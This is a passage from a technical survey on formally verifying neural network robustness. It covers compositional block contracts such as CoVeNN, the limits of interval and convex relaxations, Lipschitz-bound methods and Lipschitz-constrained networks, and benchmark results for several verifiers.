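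4. **Interpolate.** The tool guesses a box between the sampled one and the coarse one. A factor F sets how far the guess lies from the sampled box, with 0 giving the sampled box and 1 the coarse one. Only the P neurons with the widest intervals get a new guess.
5. **Verify the guess.** The verifier tries to prove that the block's outputs stay inside the guessed box.
6. **Loosen what failed.** Suppose the guess was Y ≥ −3 and the verifier could only prove Y + 3 ≥ −1. This means that Y ≥ −4, so the tool uses −4 as the bound. A failed guess therefore still gives a valid contract.
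7. **Check the last block.** If the property still can't be proved, the tool starts another round from step 3.

In the example that Duong and colleagues give, a network has inputs −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the claim is that the output y₁ is always larger than y₂. The tool cuts the network into two blocks, with two neurons at the cut. Every box in the example is symmetric around zero:

| Box at the cut | First neuron | Second neuron | Does the first block guarantee it? | Is it enough for the second block? |
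|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | ±5 | ±10 | Yes | Not proved |
| Sampled | ±2 | ±4 | No | Yes |
| Interpolated | ±3 | ±5 | Not proved | Yes |
| Loosened | ±4 | ±7 | Yes | Yes |

The loosened box works for both blocks, whereas the coarse box is too large for the second block and the sampled box is too small for the first.

Two details in the example are inconsistent. The stated interpolation factor is 0.5, which would give ±3.5 and ±7 instead of ±3 and ±5. The conference slides by Duong and colleagues mark the second block as failing for the sampled and interpolated boxes, but both boxes lie inside the loosened one, and a claim that holds on a box holds on every box inside it. The marks probably mean the tool didn't run these checks.

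CoVeNN returns either "proved" or "unknown". It never reports a violation, because a value in the box that makes the second block fail may be one that no input to the network produces.

### What CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Four were ResNets, image classifiers with connections that skip over some layers, and three were variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. They tried to prove ordinary local robustness for the classifiers. For the autoencoders, they tried to prove that the reconstruction of a slightly changed image stays close to the original image, which is also a one-run property. They tested 20 claims per network, 140 in total, and allowed each attempt up to an hour and four rounds of refinement on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

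The table shows how many of the 20 claims NeuralSAT proved alone and as part of CoVeNN:

| Network | Layers | Blocks | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet | 20 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet | 38 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
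| ResNet | 56 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet | 110 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

With αβ-CROWN, the number of problems solved rose from 11 to 59. The published abstract's best result, nearly seven times as many problems as existing verifiers solve, matches the figures of 95 against 14.

The gain comes mainly from using less memory. In a separate test on ResNets of increasing depth, both verifiers ran out of memory somewhere between 29 and 38 layers. On the three networks that fitted in memory, CoVeNN proved 20 of 30 claims, as many as NeuralSAT alone. Cutting networks into blocks made it possible to analyse larger ones, but there is no sign that it made the proofs on smaller ResNets stronger.

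Refinement added 50 proofs, 41 on the autoencoders and 9 on the 56-layer ResNet. It added none on the 110-layer ResNet, so the coarse boxes were enough for all 13 proofs there. CoVeNN proved 83 claims when it refined 64 neurons per round and 95 when it refined 128. With 256, the extra checks used up the available time and the total fell to 91 or 92. Changing the interpolation factor had little effect.

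The tool cut most networks into two blocks and the deepest into three, and left the 20-layer ResNet whole, so these are not layer-by-layer proofs. The deepest network has 110 layers, so at least one of its blocks has 37 or more, and the underlying verifier has to handle that block as a whole. The experiment shows that a proof for a very deep network can still succeed with two boxes between blocks, but it provides no evidence about a box at every layer.

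No tool solved 42 of the 140 problems. Some of the claims in those 42 problems may be false, and CoVeNN couldn't have detected that. Duong and colleagues plan to use counterexamples to find which bounds need tightening, but CoVeNN does not do this yet.

The comparison may also understate what αβ-CROWN can do. Duong and colleagues note that several of its optimisations don't support a type of layer that the autoencoders use, and that they didn't tune it as its developers would. Verifiers for whole networks have also improved. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents a technique that works in αβ-CROWN and reduces the number of subproblems in branch and bound by up to 96%. This saves time, but it may not help if a network is too large for the verifier to bound even once.

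### What interval propagation can never prove

CoVeNN searches for better boxes for a given network. Another approach is to train the network so that simple boxes are enough, but Mirman and colleagues prove that this can't fully succeed, even for three points on a line.

The classifier should give a negative output at the points −2 and 2 and a positive one at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the largest possible radius of robustness is 1. The function 1 − |x| achieves this radius, and a network can compute it as 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x). When x ranges from −r to r, each ReLU ranges from 0 to r, so interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. Interval propagation can therefore prove robustness at 0 only for radii below ½, half the true radius.

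Other networks do better, but none is perfect. For every ReLU network, whatever its depth or architecture, interval propagation fails to prove robustness at these three points for some radius below 1. The argument has two steps:

1. If the network is robust at all three points for every radius below 1, it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output is zero at both −1 and 1.
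2. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two points, there is a strictly smaller interval between them on which interval propagation can't exclude that output. Here the output is zero, so the proof fails for some radius below 1.

This theorem doesn't rule out a proof at any particular radius below 1. For example, suppose the network is 0.1 − max(0, x − 0.9) − max(0, −x − 0.9). Between −0.9 and 0.9, both ReLUs are zero, so the output is 0.1. Between 1.1 and 2.9, the first ReLU is at least 0.2, so the output is at most −0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds between −2.9 and −1.1. Interval propagation therefore proves robustness at all three points with radius 0.9.

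The result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. It applies when the points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, their labels alternate between −1 and 1, and the network outputs exactly these labels. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval propagation fails to prove robustness with radius α for at least one of them. For a radius of ½, nine points are enough for this to happen, although a robust network with one hidden layer always exists.

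Mirman and colleagues present these theorems as an explanation for a gap on CIFAR-10, where the best methods at the time could certify robustness for about 60% of images, while ordinary networks classified over 95% correctly. The theorems only weakly support this explanation. The first concerns radii all the way up to the midpoint between two points, while image benchmarks use a fixed radius, and the second applies only to very shallow networks.

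### Limits of tighter relaxations

The triangle relaxation works for the three points because it links the output of each ReLU to its input. For x between −r and r, it gives max(0, x) ≤ (x + r)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (r − x)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels x on the right and gives |x| ≤ r. So 1 − |x| is at least 1 − r, which is the exact lower bound.

But triangles also have a limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied methods that replace each activation separately with a convex region. The smallest such region for a ReLU is the triangle, so none of these methods can give a tighter bound than a linear program with a triangle at every ReLU, if they all start from the same bounds on each ReLU's input. Some verifiers instead solve the dual problem, which approaches the same bound from below, and Salman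 and colleagues prove that these can't do better either.

They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute this best bound for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This bound was only slightly better than the one from a much faster existing method. The smallest perturbation an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the methods could certify, so improving methods of this type would not close the gap. The barrier does not apply to branch and bound, to relaxations that treat several neurons jointly, or to methods based on Lipschitz constants.

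Designing the network to suit the relaxation helps only partly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions can be computed by some ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. With one input, tighter relaxations make this possible for more functions. But for some convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions of several inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes them.

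The maximum of two inputs is a simple function of this type that shows how the error arises. We can compute it as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the triangle gives max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it gets tighter bounds than the triangle allows by relaxing the weighted sum and the ReLU together. In the example, this gives max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ min(x₁, 1 − x₂), and the upper bound on the output becomes exactly 1.

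### Bounding several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations use inequalities that involve several neurons at once. For the neurons u and v above, the constraint u + v = 2 removes every unreachable point from the box. Mao and colleagues proved that rewriting the network can make these relaxations exact, while Baader and colleagues showed that rewriting cannot do this for the triangle relaxation.

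The difficulty is that the number of possible inequalities grows quickly with the number of neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) considers inequalities in which each of d chosen neurons has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 and at least two coefficients are nonzero. There are 4 of these for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method therefore selects only two or three neurons that seem to contribute most to the imprecision, and uses ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest.

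The worked example tries to prove that a small network's output is never negative. Single-neuron bounds give an output range of −0.15 to 40.1, which narrowly fails to prove this. Adding eight inequalities linking two neurons tightens the range to 0.1 to 26.1, which proves the claim. Applying the same procedure to all the relevant neurons takes twelve inequalities and gives no better result.

Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 local robustness problems for MNIST networks, with about four hours per problem. The Marabou verifier solved 202 of them with single-neuron bounds, 301 with joint bounds for a few selected neurons, and only 94 with joint bounds for nearly all neurons. Joint bounds for nearly all neurons are the tightest, but computing them takes so long that the verifier often runs out of time.

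Inequalities like these could also make block contracts more precise, since CoVeNN's boxes contain none. But a cut through 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs to choose from, and which pairs are useful depends on what the next block computes.

Even with joint inequalities, CoVeNN would still be limited by passing only a single convex set across each cut between blocks. Inside a block, its verifiers can avoid the limits of convex relaxation by splitting the problem into cases. In the example by Mao and colleagues from the previous section, no amount of refinement can prove the claim if the cut comes right after the first layer. CoVeNN would have to move the cut or pass on several boxes instead of one.

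### Can a contract be reused for other inputs?

A contract for the second half of a network guarantees that every value in some box leads to the right label. It doesn't depend on how the first half computed those values, so it should be reusable. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied how often such reuse works in practice.

The method first verifies a small region around an image, takes the resulting box at some layer, and enlarges it for as long as the rest of the network still provably gives the right label. The enlarged box is called a template. Later queries concern the same image with other changes, such as arbitrary changes to a few pixels, where each choice of pixels is a separate query. The verifier computes each query's box at the template's layer and can skip the remaining layers if that box fits inside the template.

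How much work template reuse can save depends on the layer and on how many queries fit the template. If a fraction ρ of the queries fit a template at layer k of a network with L layers, reuse saves about ρ(L − k)/L of the work, not counting the work of making and checking templates. With seven layers, a template at layer 2 that fits 80% of the queries saves 57%, while one at layer 5 that fits 95% saves only 27%.

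Das and colleagues found that matches are more common at later layers, but a match there skips less work. Networks trained to be easy to certify generally had many more matches than ordinary networks, though their match rates at layer 2 on MNIST still ranged from below 60% to about 80%, depending on the training method.

They attribute the pattern to unstable neurons, whose ReLU input intervals include both negative and positive values. If a neuron is unstable in any query that a template covers, it is unstable in the template too, and each unstable neuron adds error in later layers. When different queries make different neurons unstable, a template that covers all the queries is usually too imprecise to verify.

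An earlier policy always placed templates at layers 2 and 3, and ran at 0.86 to 1.91 times the speed without reuse. Das and colleagues wrote FastCert, a tool that tests 200 sample queries per image to decide whether to use templates and where to put them. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier policy. On one MNIST network, FastCert chose better layers and matched 88.7% of the queries, compared with 0.5% for the earlier policy. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, FastCert found no matches.

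So on some networks, contracts can be reused for different changes to one image. Reuse across images is harder, because a template applies to a second image only if the boxes for that image fit inside it. On some networks, even the queries about a single image rarely fit.

### Do trained networks have natural cuts?

If trained networks had modules with clear purposes, as ordinary software does, contracts between those modules might be short and easy to find. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this idea in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. Their modules are reduced copies of the network, one for each class, rather than blocks of consecutive layers. Each copy keeps only the neurons that its class seems to need, and the copy with the highest score determines the label.

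They call a network decomposable if it meets three conditions:

- The copies together give the same label as the original on at least 90% of the inputs near a decision boundary, which in practice means the fifth of the samples with the smallest margins.
- No two copies share more than half of the neurons that either of them uses.
- Each copy is at least 30% smaller than the original.

Only one of the four combinations of model and dataset passed: BERT, a language model, on a task with 14 categories of encyclopedia text. Its copies disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the inputs near the boundary and shared at most 36% of their neurons. BERT failed on a news task with four categories, where the disagreement was 21%. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, failed in every configuration. Their copies either used separate neurons and changed too many labels, or kept the labels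 and were nearly identical. Lee and colleagues suggest that image classifiers spread information about each class over many shared neurons.

This result is discouraging for modular proofs about image classifiers, but the evidence is indirect. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on samples and proved nothing about other inputs. Even the successful decomposition changes about one label in twenty near the boundary, so a robustness proof for the copies would not carry over to the original network. A network that can't be divided by class may still have a layer where a box loses little precision.

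The autoencoders in the CoVeNN experiment have an obvious place to cut, because their architecture forces all information through a narrow middle layer. A box there needs few bounds, and refinement has few neurons to work on. On the base and wide versions, CoVeNN proved 39 of 40 claims with at most one cut, though only 3 of them without refinement. On the deep version, it proved 5 of 20, and most of its attempts ran out of time during refinement.

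## Can a limit on change be passed from layer to layer?

A box describes the values that can occur near one reference input, so a new reference input usually needs a new box. A limit on change compares two runs directly. If a layer never increases the distance between any two inputs by more than a fixed factor, one contract for that layer can serve every image the classifier receives. But a single number is a coarse description of a layer, and the resulting error can multiply with depth. Researchers have therefore passed more than one number between layers, or trained networks for which one number is enough.

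### How the constants multiply

A block f satisfies the contract with constant L if, for every d, any two inputs at distance d give outputs at most Ld apart. The smallest such L is the block's Lipschitz constant. Suppose f has constant L₁ and the next block g has constant L₂. Two inputs at distance d give intermediate values at most L₁d apart, and g maps these to outputs at most L₂L₁d apart. So g ∘ f satisfies the contract with constant L₂L₁. This is the chaining rule, with "at most L₁d apart" as the intermediate relation.

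The constants of single layers are easy to compute (except for attention layers, which have no finite constant). Biases cancel when we subtract one run from the other. A ReLU has constant 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart. The constant of a weight matrix depends on the distance:

- For the largest coordinate change, it is the largest row sum of the matrix, ignoring signs.
- For the Euclidean distance, it is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

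The small network from the first section has hidden weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) and (2, −1). The largest absolute row sums are 2 and 3, so their product is 6, although the true constant is 4. The spectral norms are √2 and about 2.30. Their product, about 3.26, equals the true constant in the Euclidean norm because the first matrix stretches every vector by the same factor, √2.

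### From a limit on change to a robustness certificate

Suppose that the scores move by a Euclidean distance of at most Lε when the input moves by ε. The gap between two scores then changes by at most √2·Lε. This follows from (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), where a and b are the changes in the two scores. The label therefore cannot change within any distance smaller than

r = margin / (√2·L).

If change is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the factor is 2 instead of √2, as in the first section. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known constants, that this certificate takes little computation. Once L is known, a single run of the network gives the margin and therefore the radius. The certificate shows that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong.

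At the input (0.3, 0.4), the small network has a margin of 0.8, so the certified Euclidean radius is 0.8/(√2 × 3.26), or about 0.17. The nearest input where the scores are equal is (0.7, 0.8), which is 0.57 away. If we bound the gap between the scores, 1.5 − h₁ + 2h₂, instead of the two scores, the radius rises to 0.25, because the gap's weights have length √5 and its constant is therefore at most √5 × √2 ≈ 3.16. The radius is still below 0.57 because the constant has to hold everywhere. Near (0.3, 0.4) the second neuron is off and the gap changes at a rate of only √2, but it can change faster where both neurons are on.

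### The cost of switching distances

For vectors with n coordinates, the Euclidean distance can be up to √n times the largest coordinate change. A Euclidean certificate of radius r therefore covers simultaneous changes in every coordinate only up to r/√n each. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so √n is about 55. A common benchmark radius is 36/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Within this radius, an attacker can change one number by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all the numbers equally by 0.65 of a step each, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. On a 224 × 224 colour image, even a radius of 1 allows an equal change of only 0.66 of a step per number.

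The bound loosens in the same way inside a network if one block's guarantee limits the largest coordinate change and the next block's assumption limits the Euclidean distance. The bound must then be multiplied by √n, where n is the number of neurons at the cut, even if no two runs ever differ by that much in every neuron. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) derives a robustness certificate for an attention layer, whose input is a sequence of vectors called tokens. The proof makes two such conversions, first from single numbers to lengths of tokens and later from tokens to the whole sequence. For 32 tokens of 16 numbers each, the two conversions multiply the bound by √16 × √32, or about 23.

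### What the product forgets

Every number x equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x). A network can compute this difference with two neurons, u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x), and the output u − v. Since the output is x, the true constant is 1.

In the Euclidean distance, the first matrix turns x into (x, −x) and has norm √2. The second turns (u, v) into u − v and also has norm √2, so the product is 2. If we measure distance by the largest coordinate change instead, the norms are 1 and 2, with the same product. If we stack k such blocks, the network still outputs x, but the product is 2ᵏ, or 1,024 for ten blocks. Merging the neighbouring linear layers of two blocks doesn't lower the product, because the merged matrix turns (u, v) into (u − v, v − u), which has norm 2 in both distances.

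What the contract forgets is that the two neurons share the change in x between them. If x moves from −1 to 2, u rises by 2 and v falls by 1, for a total of 3. In general,

|Δu| + |Δv| = |Δx|.

A contract that limits only the largest coordinate change allows u to rise by |Δx| while v falls by |Δx|, which would change the output by twice as much as the input. If the contract instead limits the sum |Δu| + |Δv|, the proof gives a bound of exactly 1 for each block and 1 for the whole stack. The proof that the small network is globally robust used the same kind of relation, |Δh₁| + |Δh₂| ≤ 0.2. Proving such a relation requires analysing the matrix and the ReLUs together, because the matrix alone changes the two values by a total of 2|Δx| and the ReLUs then remove half of that change.

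Interval propagation is exact on this example. If x lies between −1 and 3, then u lies between 0 and 3 and v between 0 and 1, so u − v lies between −1 and 3 again, however many blocks follow. If we measure change by the largest change in any coordinate, the product of layer norms never certifies more around a given reference input than interval propagation does. This is because a weight matrix multiplies the width of a box by at most the matrix's largest absolute row sum, and a ReLU never widens the box.

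With the Euclidean distance, a limit on change can instead be tighter than a box. The sum-and-difference layers from the previous section made a box 1,024 times too wide after ten pairs. But the first matrix of each pair stretches every vector by a factor of √2, and the second shrinks every vector by the same factor. The product of their norms is exactly 1, so the Euclidean contract stays exact at any depth.

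### Tighter bounds that still compose

Computing the constant exactly takes exponential time with the algorithms that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) reviews, so most research looks for better upper bounds. The standard method is LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It relies on a fact about single neurons. If the input of a ReLU changes by Δa between two runs, its output changes by some Δz between 0 and Δa, so

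Δz·(Δa − Δz) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative weight and adds the results. It then searches for the weights that prove the smallest constant for the whole network by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. The program covers all layers at once, so it becomes slow to solve for deep networks.

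Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split this large problem into one small problem per layer. Their algorithm passes a matrix M from each layer to the next. Although they don't describe it in these terms, M defines a relational contract:

Δzᵀ M Δz ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

where Δx is the difference between the two inputs and Δz the difference between the two runs after the layer. The allowed differences form an ellipsoid, which can be long in some directions and short in others. A single constant allows a ball, which is equally wide in every direction. At the input, M is the identity matrix. Each layer then computes its own matrix from the previous one:

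M_new = Λ − ¼ Λ W M⁻¹ Wᵀ Λ,

where W is the layer's weight matrix and Λ is a diagonal matrix with the weights of its neurons' inequalities. ECLipsE chooses Λ by solving a small semidefinite program that includes the next layer's weight matrix. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, ignores the next layer and uses a simple formula, so its contract for a layer doesn't depend on anything that comes later.

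Xu and Sivaranjani tested both versions on networks with random weights, four inputs and one output. The table shows results for layers of 80 neurons. Each bound is a fraction of the product of the layer norms, with the run time on a laptop in brackets:

| Layers | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.77 (28 s) | 0.88 (0.05 s) | 0.76 (303 s) |
| 50 | 0.67 (82 s) | 0.82 (0.09 s) | none within 15 min |
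| 100 | 0.56 (157 s) | 0.75 (0.14 s) | none within 15 min |

ECLipsE is almost as tight as LipSDP and far faster, but neither improves much on the product, which is less than twice ECLipsE's bound even with 100 layers. The true constants may be much lower. On a network with ten layers of 80 neurons, ECLipsE's bound was 0.565, while an older method called CPLip proved a bound of 0.311 in under two seconds. But CPLip's run time grows quickly with depth, and it did not finish within 15 minutes on 20 layers. On four trained MNIST networks with three layers, all the methods gave similar bounds.

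LipSDP can also handle a deep network by bounding short sub-networks separately and multiplying their constants, so that only one number passes from each sub-network to the next. On a random network with 50 layers of 200 neurons, this gave a bound of 0.785 times the product of all the layer norms. ECLipsE, which passes an ellipsoid instead of a single number, gave a bound only slightly tighter, at 0.773 times the product. Both took about 23 minutes.

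Later work has mainly improved the balance between speed and tightness. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes newer methods that are often tighter than ECLipsE-Fast, and EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem without weakening its bound. The product of norms remains the easiest bound to compute for large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that methods based on LipSDP still scaled much worse.

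No method that uses only the inequality for single neurons can prove a bound below 1,024 for the example with ten blocks. The inequality allows Δz = Δa for every neuron, as if all of them were on in both runs, and each block then doubles the change. The original LipSDP paper included a variant that links pairs of neurons, which is the kind of information needed for a tighter bound here. But a later counterexample showed that this variant can return a value below the true Lipschitz constant, so it is not sound.

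Knowing the range of the inputs can tighten the bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes a range for each neuron around one reference input and uses it to narrow the possible slopes before moving on to the next layer. In the ten-block example, if x lies between 1 and 3, u is always on and v is always off, so the bound is exactly 1. If x lies between −1 and 3, either neuron can be on or off, and the bound is 1,024 again. Xu and Sivaranjani found that for very small regions their bounds come close to the network's actual rate of change at the centre. Such a contract is valid only near its reference input, so it can't be reused for every image.

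### Building the limit into the network

One can also train a network for which the product of norms is already a good bound, instead of looking for a better bound on a finished network. Usually every layer is designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too, and adding layers doesn't make the bound larger.

But layers with this limit work badly with ReLUs, an observation that Brau and colleagues attribute to a 2019 paper by Anil, Lucas and Grosse. A ReLU that is off discards part of the difference between two runs, and the later layers can't amplify what is left. For example, a network with one hidden layer can't compute |x| under this limit, even though the function's constant is 1. Let a be the vector of input weights and c the vector of output weights, each with length at most 1. At x = 1 the slope is the sum of cᵢaᵢ over the neurons that are on, which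 can equal 1 only if c = a and every neuron with a nonzero weight is on. At x = −1 the slope must be −1, which in the same way requires c = −a. Both can't be true. The steepest function of this shape that the network can compute is |x|/2.

Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the neurons into small groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so nothing is lost. With groups of two, we can compute |x| as follows:

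1. Multiply x by the weights 1/√2 and −1/√2.
2. Sort the two results, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. Multiply these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and add them up, which gives |x|.

Both weight vectors have length 1. Anil and colleagues proved that networks of this kind can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their proof measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, and Brau and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance, which most certificates use.

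ReLUs can work if the layer also passes its input on unchanged. For example, x − 2max(0, x) equals −|x|, which has constant 1. According to Brau and colleagues, a 2025 paper proved that networks built from such layers can also approximate every function with one output and a constant of at most 1.

The weight matrices should ideally be orthogonal, which means that they preserve all Euclidean distances, as rotations and reflections do. There are three main ways to achieve this during training:

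- **A penalty** in the training objective pushes each matrix towards being orthogonal. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the constant may end up slightly above 1.
- **A formula** turns any matrix θ into an orthogonal one. One choice is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is simply a rotation.
- **A special update rule** starts from orthogonal matrices and moves only to other orthogonal matrices.

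The network also has to learn large margins, because a small constant with a small margin certifies only a very small radius. A typical training objective penalises every image whose margin is below √2·Lε, where ε is the desired radius. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary ResNet, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

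The computed constant must be a true upper bound. The power method, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Such errors are one reason researchers wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs.

### How much accuracy these networks can certify

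Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. The best results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). This network keeps its matrices orthogonal with a special update rule and uses an activation that takes the absolute value of some neurons and leaves the others unchanged. Most image classifiers combine neighbouring pixels with small filters called convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel filter preserves all Euclidean distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1 (assuming the image wraps around at its edges). Such a filter shifts the image, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions.

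The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the best earlier network, from 2025. All radii are Euclidean, and accuracies are percentages:

| Data set | Radius | BRONet, clean | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, clean | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 87.2 | 67.4 | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2 | 54.5 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
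| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | – | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Both networks used extra, artificially generated training images for CIFAR-10, and BRONet also did for ImageNet. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of ImageNet images, a clear improvement on the 14.2% certified by the best earlier network in the comparison. At 36/255 the improvement is small. Hu and colleagues put it at 3%, but their table includes BRONet's result of 40.7%, only half a point below LipNeXt's. LipNeXt reached its result with about two billion parameters, and BRONet with 86 million.

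Making these networks deeper brings diminishing gains in certified accuracy. On 400 of the ImageNet classes with a radius of 1, increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers reached only 26.8%. Making the layers four times as wide, with the depth fixed at 32, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. More training data also helps, though slowly. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

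So contracts with a single number per layer can certify most CIFAR-10 images at small Euclidean radii, if the network is designed for it. On ImageNet, the limit reduces accuracy so much that the network mislabels more than 40% of images even without any disturbance.

### How verifiers do when the answer is known

Ordinary verification benchmarks often don't record whether a claim is true, so when every verifier fails, nobody knows whether the claim is false or just hard to prove. Troxell and colleagues built 225 networks and inputs that are robust by construction, and tested five verifiers on them with a limit of ten minutes each.

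One of their constructions uses the Lipschitz contract directly. It consists of D convolutional blocks, each of which multiplies the largest coordinate change by at most λ < 1. After all the blocks, an input change of ε has shrunk to at most λᴰε. With λ = 0.9 and ten blocks, about 35% of it is left. The correct class has a score of Γ at the reference input, and all other scores are always zero. If w contains the weights with which the final features enter the correct score, this score can fall by at most ‖w‖₁λᴰε, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights without their signs. The classifier is therefore robust whenever

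Γ > ‖w‖₁λᴰε.

(If other layers come before the blocks, their constant multiplies the right-hand side.)

All five verifiers proved all 50 claims of this type, with average times between 2 seconds and nearly 4 minutes. This is unsurprising because interval propagation can prove them too. The boxes shrink by the same factor λ in every block.

The results on all 225 claims were more mixed:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported as not robust | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
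|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to limited numerical precision, for example when the tested radius was 99.9% of the largest robust one. For 22 claims, all about networks with polynomial activations, they confirmed robustness only with a numerical search, so those labels are slightly less certain. In a separate test with networks that were not robust, they found a more dangerous error. One verifier, which they don't name, certified false claims because it checked several possible violations in turn and reported only the result of the last check. Its developers have since fixed the error.

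The verifiers had more trouble when the proof depended on a relation between neurons. One construction uses pairs like max(0, 1 + x) and max(0, 1 − x) from the previous section. The two neurons in a pair can't both be zero, but separate bounds on each may allow it. Of 14 claims based on many such pairs, PyRAT proved all 14, αβ-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. The verifier nnenum couldn't process these networks.

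Another construction uses differences of the form max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c) with b > c. These differences are never negative, because a ReLU preserves order, but bounding the two terms separately can give a negative lower bound. No verifier proved more than 36 of the 46 claims of this type, although the proof for a single pair takes one line.

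## Is it better to copy the network or to track differences?

A Lipschitz constant limits how much two runs can differ, but it doesn't describe the values in either run. A verifier can keep that information by working on two copies of the network. Two copies are enough to state any claim about two runs, and an exhaustive search over them can settle it. But the fast, approximate bounds that most verifiers depend on work badly on copies, because they don't preserve the relationship between the runs. Newer tools therefore also bound the difference between each neuron's values in the two runs. This gives much tighter results, although it still fails to prove some true claims.

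### Two copies and an ordinary verifier

An ordinary verifier can check whether a network's output is nonnegative for every input in a box. Boetius and Leue turn two-run claims into questions of this form by building a larger network with three parts:

1. **A generator** takes a point from a box and produces a pair of inputs that stand in relation R.
2. **Two copies** of the network N process one input each.
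3. **A checker** takes both inputs and both outputs and computes a number that is nonnegative exactly when the outputs stand in relation S.

If the generator can produce every pair in R and no others, the larger network is nonnegative on the whole box exactly when N satisfies R ⇒ S. The generator and checker are small networks with hand-picked weights:

| Claim | Generator | Checker |
|---|---|---|
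| Global robustness | Takes x and a shift of at most ε per coordinate, and produces x and the shifted input, clipped to the domain | δ minus the largest change in any output |
| Lipschitz constant at most K | Passes on any two inputs unchanged | K times the input distance, minus the output distance |
| Monotonicity in feature i | Takes any two inputs and swaps their values of feature i if the first is larger | Second output minus first output |

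Weighted sums and ReLUs are enough for all of this, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b) and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). Minima and maxima can also express "and" and "or", so the checker can handle conditions that combine several inequalities.

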